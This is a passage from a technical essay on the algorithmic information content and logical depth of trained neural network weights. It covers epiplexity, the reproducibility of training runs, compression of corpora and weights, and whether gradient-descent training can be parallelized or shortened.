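soph_{c + e log|x|}(x) ≤ depth^bb_c(x) + e log|x|

Koppel's model halts on every input, so a slightly longer program can run it on all inputs of the right length and then halt. That takes at least as long as producing x, so the busy-beaver depth of x cannot be much larger than the model's length.

For the other direction, *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (Bédard, 2020) starts with an ℓ-bit program for x that runs about as long as the slowest i-bit programs. Given about i bits of information on which programs halt, one can list all the ℓ-bit programs that finish at around the same time, of which there are at most about 2^(ℓ−i). Their outputs form a model of about i bits, and picking out x takes the remaining ℓ − i bits.

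The theorem concerns running times far longer than those of any physical computation. A program that counts to 10²⁵ before halting is barely longer than one that counts to ten, because it only has to specify the exponent. In busy-beaver units, a training run of several months therefore amounts to a constant plus a few bits. A weight file of 10¹² bits has log|x| ≈ 40, so the error term e log|x| can easily exceed the contribution of the whole run. Bédard notes that a constant number of extra bits is enough to cover even an exponential slowdown. Two weight files whose logical depths differ by a factor of a billion could therefore look the same on this scale.

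The equivalence between depth and sophistication can also fail when both are measured relative to a given string, such as the training data. Bédard attributes the gap to the information that string contains about the halting problem. If the string is the first a bits of Chaitin's omega, a program of b bits that reads it can run about as long as the slowest halting programs of a + b bits that don't have access to it, so relative depth can exceed relative sophistication by about a bits. Ordinary training data presumably contain very little of this information, so the two measures should stay close, but nobody has proved this for a real dataset.

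### The coffee automaton

Aaronson and colleagues object to logical depth on the grounds that a short program can produce intricate patterns quickly. Their example is a simulated cup of coffee, a square grid that starts with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. At each step, the program swaps two neighboring cells with different contents. The cup is easy to describe at the start, when it has two layers, and at the end, when everything is mixed. In between, tendrils of cream extend into the coffee.

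To measure this, they averaged nearby cells, sorted the averages into three levels and compressed the result with gzip. The compressed size rose and then fell. Its peak grew in proportion to the grid's side length, and the number of steps to reach it grew only in proportion to the number of cells.

Bennett could accept that such a pattern is shallow, since he meant to measure work that cannot be skipped rather than visual intricacy. But the example shows that intricate circuits in a network's weights are not by themselves evidence that producing them required a long computation.

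Sophistication works no better for the coffee. The program is short and uses coin tosses, so the state of the cup almost certainly has low sophistication at every stage. Aaronson and colleagues suggest limiting the model's computing time, which would block that argument. But simply replacing K(x) with Kᵗ(x) in Koppel's definition doesn't work. Finzi and colleagues point out that an interpreter with a built-in timeout halts on every input, so it could again be the model of every string.

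### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues avoid this collapse by modeling a source of data instead of a single string. Their model must compute, within a time limit, the probability of any string it receives. Short codes that take too long to find therefore don't count.

Let X be a random dataset of n bits. The candidate models are programs that can, within T(n) steps, both draw a sample and compute the probability P(x) of a given string x. The best one minimizes the expected length of a two-part description:

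P* = argmin { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

S_T is the epiplexity, the structure that an observer with time T can extract from the data. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that observer. For n coin tosses, H_T is about n and S_T is a constant. Finzi and colleagues prove nearly the same result for the output of a cryptographically secure pseudorandom generator when observers are limited to polynomial time. A short program generates this output, but no such observer can find a pattern in it.

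Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as the models. The size of a network's stored weights would greatly overstate the information in them, so both of their methods encode the training run instead.

The simpler method, prequential coding, uses the loss curve. Let Pᵢ be the network just before it trains on example Zᵢ, and P_M the final network:

|P| ≈ Σ ( log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ) )

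This is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If the loss averages half a bit per token above its final value over a million tokens, the area is 500,000 bits. The area is almost zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for trivial data, because the loss falls at once. The method is only a heuristic. It subtracts one upper bound from another, which needn't give a bound, and it doesn't show that a program of the resulting length would run within the time limit.

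Requential coding is more rigorous than the loss-curve method. A student network trains on samples generated by a teacher network, which is usually a series of checkpoints from a run on real data. Encoding each sample takes roughly as many bits as the KL divergence from teacher to student, which is the average number of extra bits used when the teacher's output is encoded with the student's predictions instead of the teacher's own. The sum over all steps is the length of an actual program that replays the student's training. Requential coding takes two to ten times as long as the loss-curve method, and its estimates are typically several times smaller. The two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

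### Experiments with epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict cellular automata, in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbors. The model saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later, with 100 million training tokens per rule. Rule 15 produces periodic patterns, which the model quickly learned to predict, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. On rule 30, whose patterns look chaotic, the model made no progress, which gave maximal entropy and no epiplexity. On rule 54, which produces moving patterns that collide, the loss kept falling slowly and the epiplexity was high. The programs for the three rules are about equally short and take the same time to run, so neither length nor running time explains the difference.

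More computing power can also lower epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues compared a model that predicted the final state of rule 54 directly with one that could write out the intermediate states. With little compute, the direct model did better, and its epiplexity rose as it presumably learned more kinds of patterns and collisions. Above a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step model did better and epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because that model had learned the simple rule and applied it repeatedly. Until then, a longer program had made up for a lack of time, much like the fast program in the earlier example with three programs.

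A learner may also need more structure than the process that generated the data. Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of 512 symbols from random tables of transition probabilities between eight symbols, and hid some rows of each table from the model. The generating program only looked up probabilities, but the model had to use the visible rows and estimate the hidden ones from the sequence. Epiplexity was higher when some rows were hidden than when all or none were.

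Epiplexity also depends on the order of the data. In a chess experiment, one model was trained on the moves of each game followed by the final board, and another on the final board followed by the moves. Putting the board first made prediction harder but gave higher epiplexity. After further training, both models solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the board-first model was clearly better at judging which side had the advantage.

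The researchers trained models of up to 160 million parameters on natural data, with a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99 percent of the information in the images was random to the models, mostly the exact values of pixels. Even in text, structure was only a tiny fraction of the total information.

Estimates for larger datasets rely on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the losses of many training runs. If the loss approaches its limit in proportion to (D/D₀)^(−β) after D tokens, and computing power is plentiful, the area under the curve for a dataset of N tokens is

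S = β/(1 − β) · D₀^β · N^(1−β)

With β = 0.3, for example, ten times as much data contains about five times as much extractable structure.

### Limits of epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues prove that if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, the epiplexity of some data sources grows at least as fast as log n. This lower bound is far below their estimates for text, and the proof doesn't identify a particular source. The estimates depend on the architecture, the training method and how well the researchers tuned the settings, since a better program might exist outside the family they searched. High epiplexity also doesn't guarantee that the structure is useful for a given task.

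The result also depends on what the observer already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, points out that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse once the learner receives the simulator's code. The rule 54 experiment suggests that the code helps only if the learner has time to run it, and that a learner without that time still has to learn the patterns. For a trained network, the training code and data are the equivalent of the simulator. They determine the weights completely, but they are of little use to someone who lacks the compute to rerun the training.

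### Three kinds of weights

Consider initial weights chosen by coin tosses, weights that have memorized labels chosen by coin tosses, and weights trained on structured data. A program for the memorizing network is given the inputs but not the labels, while a program for the network trained on structured data is given the entire dataset.

| Measure | Random initial weights | Memorized random labels | Structured data |
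|---|---|---|---|
| Logical depth | low (proved) | at most the training time (proved), perhaps close to it (expected) | at most the training time (proved), perhaps close to it (expected) |
| Sophistication | low (proved) | low (proved) | at most the length of the training code, settings and seed (proved) |
| Kt | about the size of the file (proved) | at least one bit per label (proved) | at most the code, settings and seed plus the logarithm of the training time (proved) |
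| Computational depth, for a time limit well below the training time | near zero (proved) | high if training has no shortcut (expected) | high if training has no shortcut (expected) |
| Epiplexity of the source | constant (proved) | constant (proved) | high (expected, and supported by estimates) |

The proofs for random weights and labels hold with high probability rather than for every outcome. If a pseudorandom generator produces the initial weights from a seed, their Kt falls to little more than the length of the generator and the seed. Their epiplexity stays near zero if the generator is cryptographically secure.

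Running the memorizing network on its inputs recovers the labels, so the weights must contain at least as many bits as the labels, up to a constant. The weights still have low sophistication, because short training code and coin tosses produced them, and the argument of Aaronson and colleagues applies to any such process. If the program were also given the random labels, all the proved bounds on the file itself would be the same as for structured data, since in both cases a short recipe turns the given data into the weights.

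The sophistication of weights trained on structured data might be much higher if the data must be described too. However, no one could prove this for a particular file of weights. Finzi and colleagues note that, by a theorem of Chaitin's, a formal system cannot prove that any specific string has a complexity above some constant, often no more than a few thousand bits. The same limit applies to sophistication.

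Epiplexity is the only measure in the table that is expected to separate learning from memorizing, but a careless estimate can confuse the two. If a network trains repeatedly on the same randomly labeled examples, its training loss falls almost to zero, and the area under the loss curve includes every memorized label as if it were structure. In nearly all their experiments, Finzi and colleagues avoid this by using each example only once, so the loss always comes from data the network has not yet trained on.

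## How short the recipe for a trained network is

A training recipe stays short as long as it can use rules to generate details instead of listing them. For example, microgpt's script sets one seed instead of listing 4,192 starting weights. Larger runs have many more details that affect the final weights, and the recipe has to record every detail that no rule determines.

### What an exact replay needs

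An exact replay needs everything in the training recipe, including the code, the version of every library it calls, and a record of any outside responses. The order of the data usually adds very little to the recipe's length. Listing which of its 32,000 names microgpt reads at each of its 1,000 steps would take about 15,000 bits, while a seed and a shuffling routine take a few hundred. *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (2026) warns that a plain integer seed may not capture the internal state of a modern random number generator, and advises researchers to save the full state. For Python's standard generator, that state is about 20,000 bits, which is still tiny compared with a file of weights.

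The order of additions is harder to specify, and it matters because computers round as they go. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most training, splits a long sum among thousands of units, so the result depends on how it combines the parts. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two training runs that differ only in small rounding effects like these produce meaningfully different models.

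If a training run adds the parts of a sum in the order they finish, replaying the run requires a record of that order. With 1,024 GPUs each contributing one part, there are 1,024! possible orders, so recording one order takes about 8,770 bits. For one such sum per step over 656,000 training steps, the record takes about 0.7 GB. Real training involves far more sums, so a full record could be larger than the weights.

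A fixed order makes the record unnecessary but slows the computation. *DASH* (2026) reports that making attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to each other, deterministic can lower throughput by up to 37.9 percent. Its scheduling method recovers part of the loss by making the step that computes gradients up to 1.28 times as fast.

Outputs can also vary with the number of requests that a chip processes together, because GPU programs often split a sum differently when that number changes. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab identified this cause in September 2025 and rewrote the programs. A model with eight billion weights then gave identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs, though throughput fell by about 61.5 percent. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, cut that drop to about 34 percent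 and helped extend the method to reinforcement learning.

Other groups have fixed the order across different machines. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) keeps the order the same however many GPUs share a calculation. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) makes the order depend only on the sizes of the matrices, and gets identical bits from one type of layer on three generations of Nvidia chips. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* lists DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese language model, as having an end-to-end deterministic training system, so the method also works at the largest scale.

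A deterministic run repeats exactly on the same machine but may give different bits on another type of chip. *OPEN-1B* (2026) aims for identical bits on any hardware. The project fixes the data stream with a seed and lists of the corpus files, and supplies a tool that lets anyone rerun any step of pretraining on Nvidia GPUs, Apple chips or ordinary processors. Getting the same bits on any hardware also shortens the recipe, because the recipe for a run that repeats only on one type of GPU has to describe how that GPU adds numbers.

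The slowdowns hardly matter for logical depth. Even a 61.5 percent loss of throughput makes a run only about 2.6 times as long, while training a large network takes many orders of magnitude longer than copying its weights.

### AlphaZero: data from the rules of a game

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without using any human games. Finzi and colleagues present it as a puzzle for information theory because the rules of the games and the learning algorithm are simple to describe, yet the resulting networks are large and play at a superhuman level.

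David Silver and colleagues described the system in a 2018 paper in *Science*. The main part of the network has 19 blocks, each with two layers that apply 3 × 3 filters to 256 channels. Each layer has 9 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 weights, so the blocks hold about 22 million, or 90 MB at four bytes each. If we allow a generous million bytes for the code, including the rules of chess, the recipe is about ninety times shorter than the weights.

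AlphaZero played 44 million games in its chess training run. A record of them would take gigabytes, but the recipe doesn't need to include one because the program generates the games as it runs. Before each move, AlphaZero explored 800 continuations using its network. At around a hundred moves per game, that makes several trillion network evaluations. The weights are therefore a good candidate for logical depth even when the program is given no outside data. A program that stores the weights and prints them contains some 700 million redundant bits, and the only known short program that produces them is very slow.

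This bit count assumes a run in which every event follows from the code and the seed. In the actual system, thousands of processors played games while others updated the network, so which version of the network played which game depended on the machines' timing. Recording the version for each game in four bytes would take 176 MB, about twice the size of the weights. A run of AlphaZero that played and trained in a fixed order would not need this record, but it would produce a different network from the historical one.

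### Olmo 3: a corpus larger than the weights

Most language models learn from text that no short program can generate. The Allen Institute for AI published the data, code and intermediate checkpoints of its Olmo 3 models along with the weights, so readers can compare the sizes of these parts. Most of the token counts below come from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), and the GPU-hours come from *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026). Four bytes per token is the convention in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

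| | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Training code and libraries (generous allowance) | 0.1 GB | 0.1 GB |
| Weights, at two bytes each | 14 GB | 64 GB |
| Pretraining tokens | 5.93 trillion | 5.5 trillion |
| Pretraining data, at four bytes per token | 23.7 TB | 22 TB |
| GPU-hours for the base model shared by all variants | 246,513 | 1,120,912 |

The allowance for code covers about a million lines. Pretraining the 32B model took roughly 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, at about six per weight for each token.

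The pretraining data take up about 340 times as much space as the weights of the 32B model, and 1,700 times as much as those of the 7B model. Some of the data are repeats, which add almost nothing to the length of the recipe. For example, 34 billion tokens from mathematical web pages are repeated to fill 152 billion tokens of the training mix. But most of the mix is web pages and academic papers, and Ettinger and colleagues removed duplicates from these before choosing which high-quality pages to repeat. Starting from the raw web crawl and including the filtering code would not shorten the recipe either, because the crawl is much larger, at 252.6 billion documents.

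A bit-for-bit replay of the original run would also need a record of what changed or failed during training. Pretraining of the 32B model started on 512 GPUs and moved to 1,024 after about nine and a half days, which can change the order of additions. The run resumed after crashes, and the engineers improved some of the software while runs were in progress. The published training mixes are reconstructions that contain all the tokens the program used, but a replay would also need their exact order.

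In the next stage, the team trained the 32B model twice on 100 billion tokens, with different seeds for the data order. They then averaged the two sets of weights, so a replay has to carry out both runs.

By contrast, a replay leaves out most of the work that went into finding the recipe. Morrison and colleagues attribute 82.2 percent of the 8.34 million GPU-hours for the Olmo 3 family to experiments, failed runs and other development, not counting generating synthetic data. The share was 68.5 percent for pretraining and over 91 percent for every stage of post-training. Such experiments often add very little to the recipe. For example, one comparison of four learning rates used 256 GPUs per run for 36 hours, or about 37,000 GPU-hours, but specifying which run to keep takes only two bits.

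Reinforcement learning raises the same timing problem as AlphaZero. Morrison and colleagues report that this stage of the 32B reasoning model processed about 18.7 billion tokens of answers that the model had written itself. To save time, the system updated the weights while the model was still writing answers. Storing these tokens at four bytes each would take 75 GB, more than the weights take. With deterministic inference, a much shorter record of when each update arrived would be enough to regenerate the tokens.

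### Compressing the data by retraining

A good language model can compress its own training data, so a compressed corpus plus the training code might be shorter than the weights. One way to compress the data is prequential coding, the basis of the loss-curve estimate of epiplexity. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier, 2018) examines this method. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first piece of data using the network's predictions, so a piece with predicted probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. The receiver decodes it, both networks train on it in exactly the same way, and the process repeats with the next piece. The length of the message is the whole area under the loss curve, whereas the epiplexity estimate includes only the part above the final loss. The message never contains the weights,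 but the receiver ends up with both the data and a trained network. In one of Blier and Ollivier's experiments, the labels of 50,000 small pictures in ten categories took about 45,000 bits when the receiver already had the pictures, compared with 166,000 bits without a model.

Fabrice Bellard's compression program NNCP applies the same idea to files. Its decompressor starts with an untrained network, predicts the next symbol, reads the correction from the compressed file, and updates the network before predicting again. The decompressor has to repeat the compressor's training exactly, because a single difference in rounding could change a prediction and garble everything after it. On the *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, NNCP shrinks a billion bytes of Wikipedia to about 107 million, including the program, but compressing and decompressing each take nearly three days. Gzip takes less than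 a minute but leaves more than 320 million bytes.

At roughly three bits per token, compression would shrink the 5.5 trillion training tokens of Olmo 3 32B from 22 TB to about 2 TB, which is still over thirty times the size of the weights. To match the weights, the compressed text would have to take less than a tenth of a bit per token.

The result is different for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. It has 175 billion weights, or 350 GB at two bytes each, and was trained on 300 billion tokens. At three bits per token, the data would take about 113 GB. The data plus the code could therefore be a much shorter description of GPT-3 than its weights, although recovering the weights from it would mean repeating the training run.

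Whether the training data or the weights take more bits to describe depends on the number of training tokens per weight. If each token takes three bits and each weight takes 16, the two descriptions are equally long at a little over five tokens per weight. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per weight, Olmo 3 32B on 172 and Olmo 3 7B on 847. Developers now train on far more text per weight than in 2020, so for recent models the data are usually the longer description.

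### Compressing the weights directly

Fast methods can also compress the weights by about a third without losing any information. In the common bfloat16 format, a number consists of one sign bit, eight exponent bits that give its order of magnitude, and seven bits for its leading digits. The weights in a layer tend to follow a bell curve around zero. On such a curve, over three quarters of the values have one of three exponents, so a code that uses fewer bits for common exponents needs about 2.5 bits per exponent on average instead of eight. The signs and digits look random, so they still need their eight bits, and a weight takes about 10.5 bits in total instead of 16. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) describes a format called DFloat11 that stores real language models at about 11 bits per weight and that GPUs can decode as the model runs.

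A compressor that counts exponents finds only the simplest kind of regularity. In *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026) looked for more general patterns. They rounded the weights to a small number of levels, wrote each level in binary, and put the first bits of all the weights in one array, the second bits in another, and so on. They then cut each array into blocks of at most 4 × 4 bits and looked up every block in a table based on how often small Turing machines produce it. Blocks that many of these machines produce count as simple.

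By this estimate, the complexity of the weights falls as a network learns and rises when it overfits, fitting its training examples at the expense of new ones. In 100 trained image networks with up to 100 million weights, most of the reduction in complexity, compared with random weights, was in the leading bits. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues suggest that one can discard the trailing bits if training has not made them simpler. That may be enough to reproduce a network's behavior, but the exact weights include every trailing bit. Their theorem allows each discarded bit to add as much as one bit of complexity.

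The method also can't show whether the trailing bits are truly random. A table of small blocks would not reveal that the digits of pi come from a short program. It could also miss a regularity that takes a long computation to uncover, which is the kind that would make a file deep.

### From bit counts to depth

At 11 bits per weight, a compressed copy of Olmo 3 32B takes about 44 GB, or 350 billion bits. It is the shortest description of the exact weights among those considered here, and a computer can unpack it in minutes. So the fact that training took 10²⁴ operations doesn't prove that the weights are deep. With the corpus included, the program that replays training is far longer than the compressed copy, so it doesn't prove that the copy is redundant.

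The size of the corpus doesn't prove the weights shallow either, because the compressed copy shows only that they are shallow at significance levels above 350 billion bits. Suppose that some unknown program is 1,000 bits shorter than the compressed copy and takes years to output the weights. The copy then contains about 1,000 redundant bits. If every other fast program contains at least as many, the weights are deep at a significance level of 1,000, even though those bits are only a few billionths of the file. Part of the redundancy could come from the data, since a network that has memorized part of an ephemeris stores bits that a long calculation could have supplied.

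Relative depth, which treats the corpus as given, leads to a clearer result. The recipe then consists of the code, the settings, the seeds and any necessary records, which take up at most 0.1 GB, or 0.8 billion bits, if the run was deterministic. Replacing the compressed copy with this recipe would save about 349 billion bits, so the copy fails Bennett's test at every significance level up to that figure. The replay passes at every level above 0.8 billion bits. Between these two levels, the depth of the weights relative to the corpus is the full training time unless some faster program also passes.

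The thesis that trained networks are deep is therefore best stated as a claim about depth relative to the training corpus. Whether it holds then depends on whether there are faster ways to train. The distinction between relative and unconditional depth hardly matters for AlphaZero, which needs no corpus, and even the unconditional claim remains plausible for GPT-3.

### A network stored as a list of seeds

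Even when a recipe is much shorter than the weights, the search that found the network may have nothing to do with its depth. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, trained networks with more than four million weights to play Atari video games without using gradients. They started with 1,000 random networks and let each one play. The 20 best became the parents of the next generation, and each child was a copy of a parent with a little random noise added to every weight:

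θₙ = θₙ₋₁ + σ ε(τₙ)

Here θₙ stands for the weights after n mutations, σ for the size of the noise, and ε(τₙ) for the noise vector given by the seed τₙ. The best network also passed unchanged into the next generation.

The seeds in a network's line of descent are enough to rebuild it. Each seed takes 28 bits, and one more seed determines the starting weights. The final networks took up 8,000 to 50,000 times less space in this form. For four million weights at four bytes each, that is about 90 to 570 seeds. Such and colleagues note that the method works only for networks that evolved this way. In ordinary training, the data determine the direction of every update, so no short seed can replace that update.

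There are three obvious programs for a network with 500 seeds:

| Program | What it has to contain | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Print the weights | 128 million bits of weights | copying 4 million numbers |
| Replay the seeds | 14,000 bits of seeds and a short routine | about 2 billion additions, plus making the noise |
| Rerun the search | the search code, the game, an emulator and one master seed | at least 6 × 10¹⁵ multiplications |

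The noise came from a large precomputed table, and a 28-bit seed can point to any of 268 million places in it. Storing that many numbers would take about 1 GB, more than sixty times as much as the network. The replay program stays short only if it generates the table from a separate seed, which takes a few seconds on a modern computer.

Rerunning the search takes much longer. In the longest experiments, the networks played six billion game frames, which required 1.5 billion evaluations of a network. This took about a day on a desktop computer with four GPUs. A program that reruns the search must also include the game, because the scores determine which networks survive. A standard Atari cartridge holds 4,096 bytes, or 32,768 bits, so the game alone is more than twice as long as the list of seeds. The emulator, a program that imitates the console, adds thousands of lines of code.

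The search program is longer and slower than the replay program, so it is no evidence that the list of seeds is redundant. At any significance level above the length of the replay program, the network is shallow, with a depth of seconds rather than a day. But if the game and the emulator don't count toward program length, the search program might be shorter than the list. The replay program would then be redundant by the difference in length, and the network could be deep relative to the game at low significance levels.

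Such and colleagues point out that the seeds could be even shorter, since each needs only enough bits to tell apart the children of one parent. With 1,000 children per generation, ten bits are always enough. A recipe covering 500 generations then takes 5,000 bits, because it doesn't include the networks that weren't selected.

Some good networks needed no mutations. In the game Frostbite, less than an hour of trying random networks found one that scored 3,620 points. Its median score was 3,170 in 200 further tests with varied starts. DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method, averaged 797 points after seven to ten days of training. A single seed determines the random network's exact weights.

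Malladi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned large language models in a similar way in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*. Their method, MeZO, shifts all the weights slightly in a random direction z, then in the opposite direction, and measures the loss L both times:

g = (L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)) / 2ε

It then moves the weights by −ηgz, where η is the learning rate. A random seed generates all the directions, so only g has to be recorded at each step. At two bytes per number, 20,000 steps take 40,000 bytes, however large the model is. Someone who has the original model and this record can rebuild the fine-tuned weights by adding up random vectors, without the training text and without calculating any losses.

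## Whether the training computation can be shortened

Ordinary pretraining leaves no record as short as the list of random seeds that reproduces an evolved network. The pretrained weights are logically deep relative to the training data only if no other short program can produce them from that data much faster than rerunning the training.

For exact weights w, the relevant quantity is the relative depth Dₛ(w|data). For behavior, any network close enough to w will do, so the quantity becomes

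min { Dₛ(v|data) : d(v, w) ≤ ε }

Here d measures how differently two networks respond, for example by the gap between their losses on new text or the share of prompts they answer differently. Since w is one of the candidates, this minimum is never larger than the depth of the exact weights. A shortcut to the behavior lowers the minimum without changing the depth of the exact weights.

Depth also depends on how time is counted. Bennett's standard definition counts all the steps of a serial machine, so a thousand chips working for a day count about as much as one chip working for a thousand days. A parallel version counts only the longest chain of operations that must run in sequence. Extra hardware can't shorten the time on a parallel machine below the length of that chain.

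### Why each update needs the one before

Gradient descent computes each gradient at the current weights, which depend on all earlier updates. Take a single weight w with loss w⁴/4, whose gradient is w³, and a learning rate of 0.1. Starting from 1, the first step gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.729 = 0.8271. Computing both gradients at the starting point to save time would give 0.8 instead.

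The loss hw²/2 has gradient hw, so each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the weight by the same factor, 1 − ηh. After T steps the weight is (1 − ηh)ᵀ times its starting value. For a million steps, repeated squaring computes this power in about 20 squarings and a few extra multiplications. Any chain of linear operations can be combined into one linear operation, but the gradient of a neural network is not linear in the weights. Even in the linear case, the formula matches the trained weight only up to rounding error, because a computer rounds after every training step and the formula leaves out those roundings.

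Pretraining Olmo 3 32B took 5.5 trillion tokens at about 8.4 million tokens per step, or about 656,000 steps. The total was 10²⁴ operations, about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ per step. Chips can perform most of the operations within a step in parallel, because the gradient of a batch is the average of the gradients of its examples, but the steps have to run one after another.

### The critical batch size

A developer can cut the number of steps by putting more examples into each batch. The average over a larger batch is a less noisy estimate of the true gradient, so each step can be larger. But once the noise is small, averaging over still more examples hardly improves the direction. Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI described the trade-off in 2018 with a formula for the number of steps K needed to reach a given loss with batch size B:

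K(B) = K_min (1 + B_crit/B)

| Batch size | Steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ B_crit | 5 K_min | 1.25 K_min B_crit |
| B_crit | 2 K_min | 2 K_min B_crit |
| 4 B_crit | 1.25 K_min | 5 K_min B_crit |
| 16 B_crit | 1.06 K_min | 17 K_min B_crit |

B_crit is the critical batch size. Increasing the batch size from B_crit/4 to 4B_crit cuts the number of training steps by a factor of four but quadruples the total work. Beyond that, almost all the extra hardware is wasted, because no batch size can reduce the number of steps below the minimum, K_min.

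Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size directly, using a slightly different definition. They took checkpoints of two OLMo models, with one and seven billion weights, and trained each checkpoint for two billion more tokens at several batch sizes. They defined the critical size as the largest batch whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss with smaller batches. For both models, it started near zero, grew quickly and leveled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. By starting with a small batch and doubling it twice, they trained the smaller model to a slightly better loss with 43 percent fewer steps. The usual indirect estimate, based on how much gradients vary between examples, was too low by several orders of magnitude.

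At 17 million tokens per step, Olmo 3 32B would have needed about 330,000 steps. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) quotes a formula that puts the critical batch for a run on D tokens at 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens. For 5.5 trillion tokens, that gives a batch of about 22 million tokens and a run of about 250,000 steps. Both estimates are extrapolated from much smaller runs, but they suggest that larger batches could have cut the number of steps by a factor of two or three with little extra computation. If the formula holds, the number of steps at the critical batch grows as D^0.53, so ten times as much data requires about 3.4 times as many steps. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) finds that the number of steps to a target loss depends on the amount of data but changes little with model size.

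According to *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), the 2018 formula does not fit runs that hold the learning rate constant for most of training and lower it at the end, which is now a common schedule. Larger batches also have diminishing returns in reinforcement learning. In experiments reported in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), larger batches at first reduced the number of updates in proportion to their size, but the largest ones saved less than that.

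All of this concerns the trained network's behavior. A run with a different batch size follows a different path and ends at different weights, even if it reaches the same loss.

### Computing many steps at once

To keep the original path, one can instead compute many steps of the same run in parallel. One guesses the entire sequence of weights, checks all the steps at once, and uses the errors to improve the guess. When every state follows from the one before it, the sequence is the one that step-by-step training would have produced.

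Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, worked out when this is faster. They consider any process sₜ = fₜ(sₜ₋₁) and list iterative optimization among the examples. What matters is whether a small disturbance dies out or grows:

‖sₜ − s′ₜ‖ ≈ e^(λt) ‖s₀ − s′₀‖

If λ is negative, the parallel method takes time of order (log T)² for T steps. For 656,000 steps, (log₂ T)² is about 370, so the potential gain is large. If λ is positive, the method converges too slowly to be useful. Suppose a guess gets the first state slightly wrong and then follows the rule perfectly. Only one step fails the check, and only slightly, but the last state may be far from the true one, so the check gives almost no indication of how wrong the guess is.

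Gonzalez and colleagues do not report where a large training run falls. Since rounding differences alone can lead two runs to meaningfully different models, small disturbances probably grow during at least part of training. Size is also an obstacle. The standard version of the method uses a matrix that relates every number in one state to every number in the next, or about 10²¹ entries per step for 32 billion weights. Storing the guessed weights alone for all 656,000 steps of Olmo 3 32B would take about 42 million gigabytes.

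The approach does work for small networks. In *ParaTTT*, Loo, Tumma and colleagues (2026) study language models with a layer that contains a small network, which takes one gradient step per token. The earlier method computed the gradients for a block of tokens using the weights from the start of the block, which is the mistake in the example with 0.8 and 0.8271. ParaTTT instead starts from a guess at the gradients. With the gradients fixed, the rest of the calculation is linear and easy to do in parallel, and its result gives a better guess. On texts of about 4,000 tokens, two rounds were as accurate as the block method and 32 times faster. The sequential result is a fixed point of the procedure, but Loo and colleagues prove convergence only for a two-layer version under certain conditions, and in practice they stop after a few rounds.

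*OptEx* (2024) applies a related idea to optimization in general, using a statistical model of the gradients to run several iterations approximately in parallel. An approximate method can reach a similar loss, but it doesn't reproduce the exact weights that sequential training would.

Stored checkpoints offer an exact shortcut. With a thousand evenly spaced checkpoints and a thousand clusters, one could replay all segments of a run at once and confirm the result a thousand times faster. But each checkpoint is at least as large as the final weights, so a program that contains even one is no shorter than a program that contains the final weights. None of these methods reduces the total work, and most add to it, so they affect only the parallel version of depth.

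### Limits on parallel optimization

Optimization theory gives lower bounds on the number of sequential rounds an algorithm needs. In the usual setting, the algorithm can evaluate an unknown function and its slope at many points in each round, and it gets the results before the next round. *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (2018) proves that for some convex (bowl-shaped) functions with kinks, evaluating a number of points per round that is polynomial in the dimension gives no better convergence rate than evaluating one. However, *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization* (Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) shows that gradient descent stays optimal for only about √d rounds in d dimensions, after which a better parallel method exists. For 32 billion weights, √d is about 180,000, which is fewer than the number of steps in the Olmo run.

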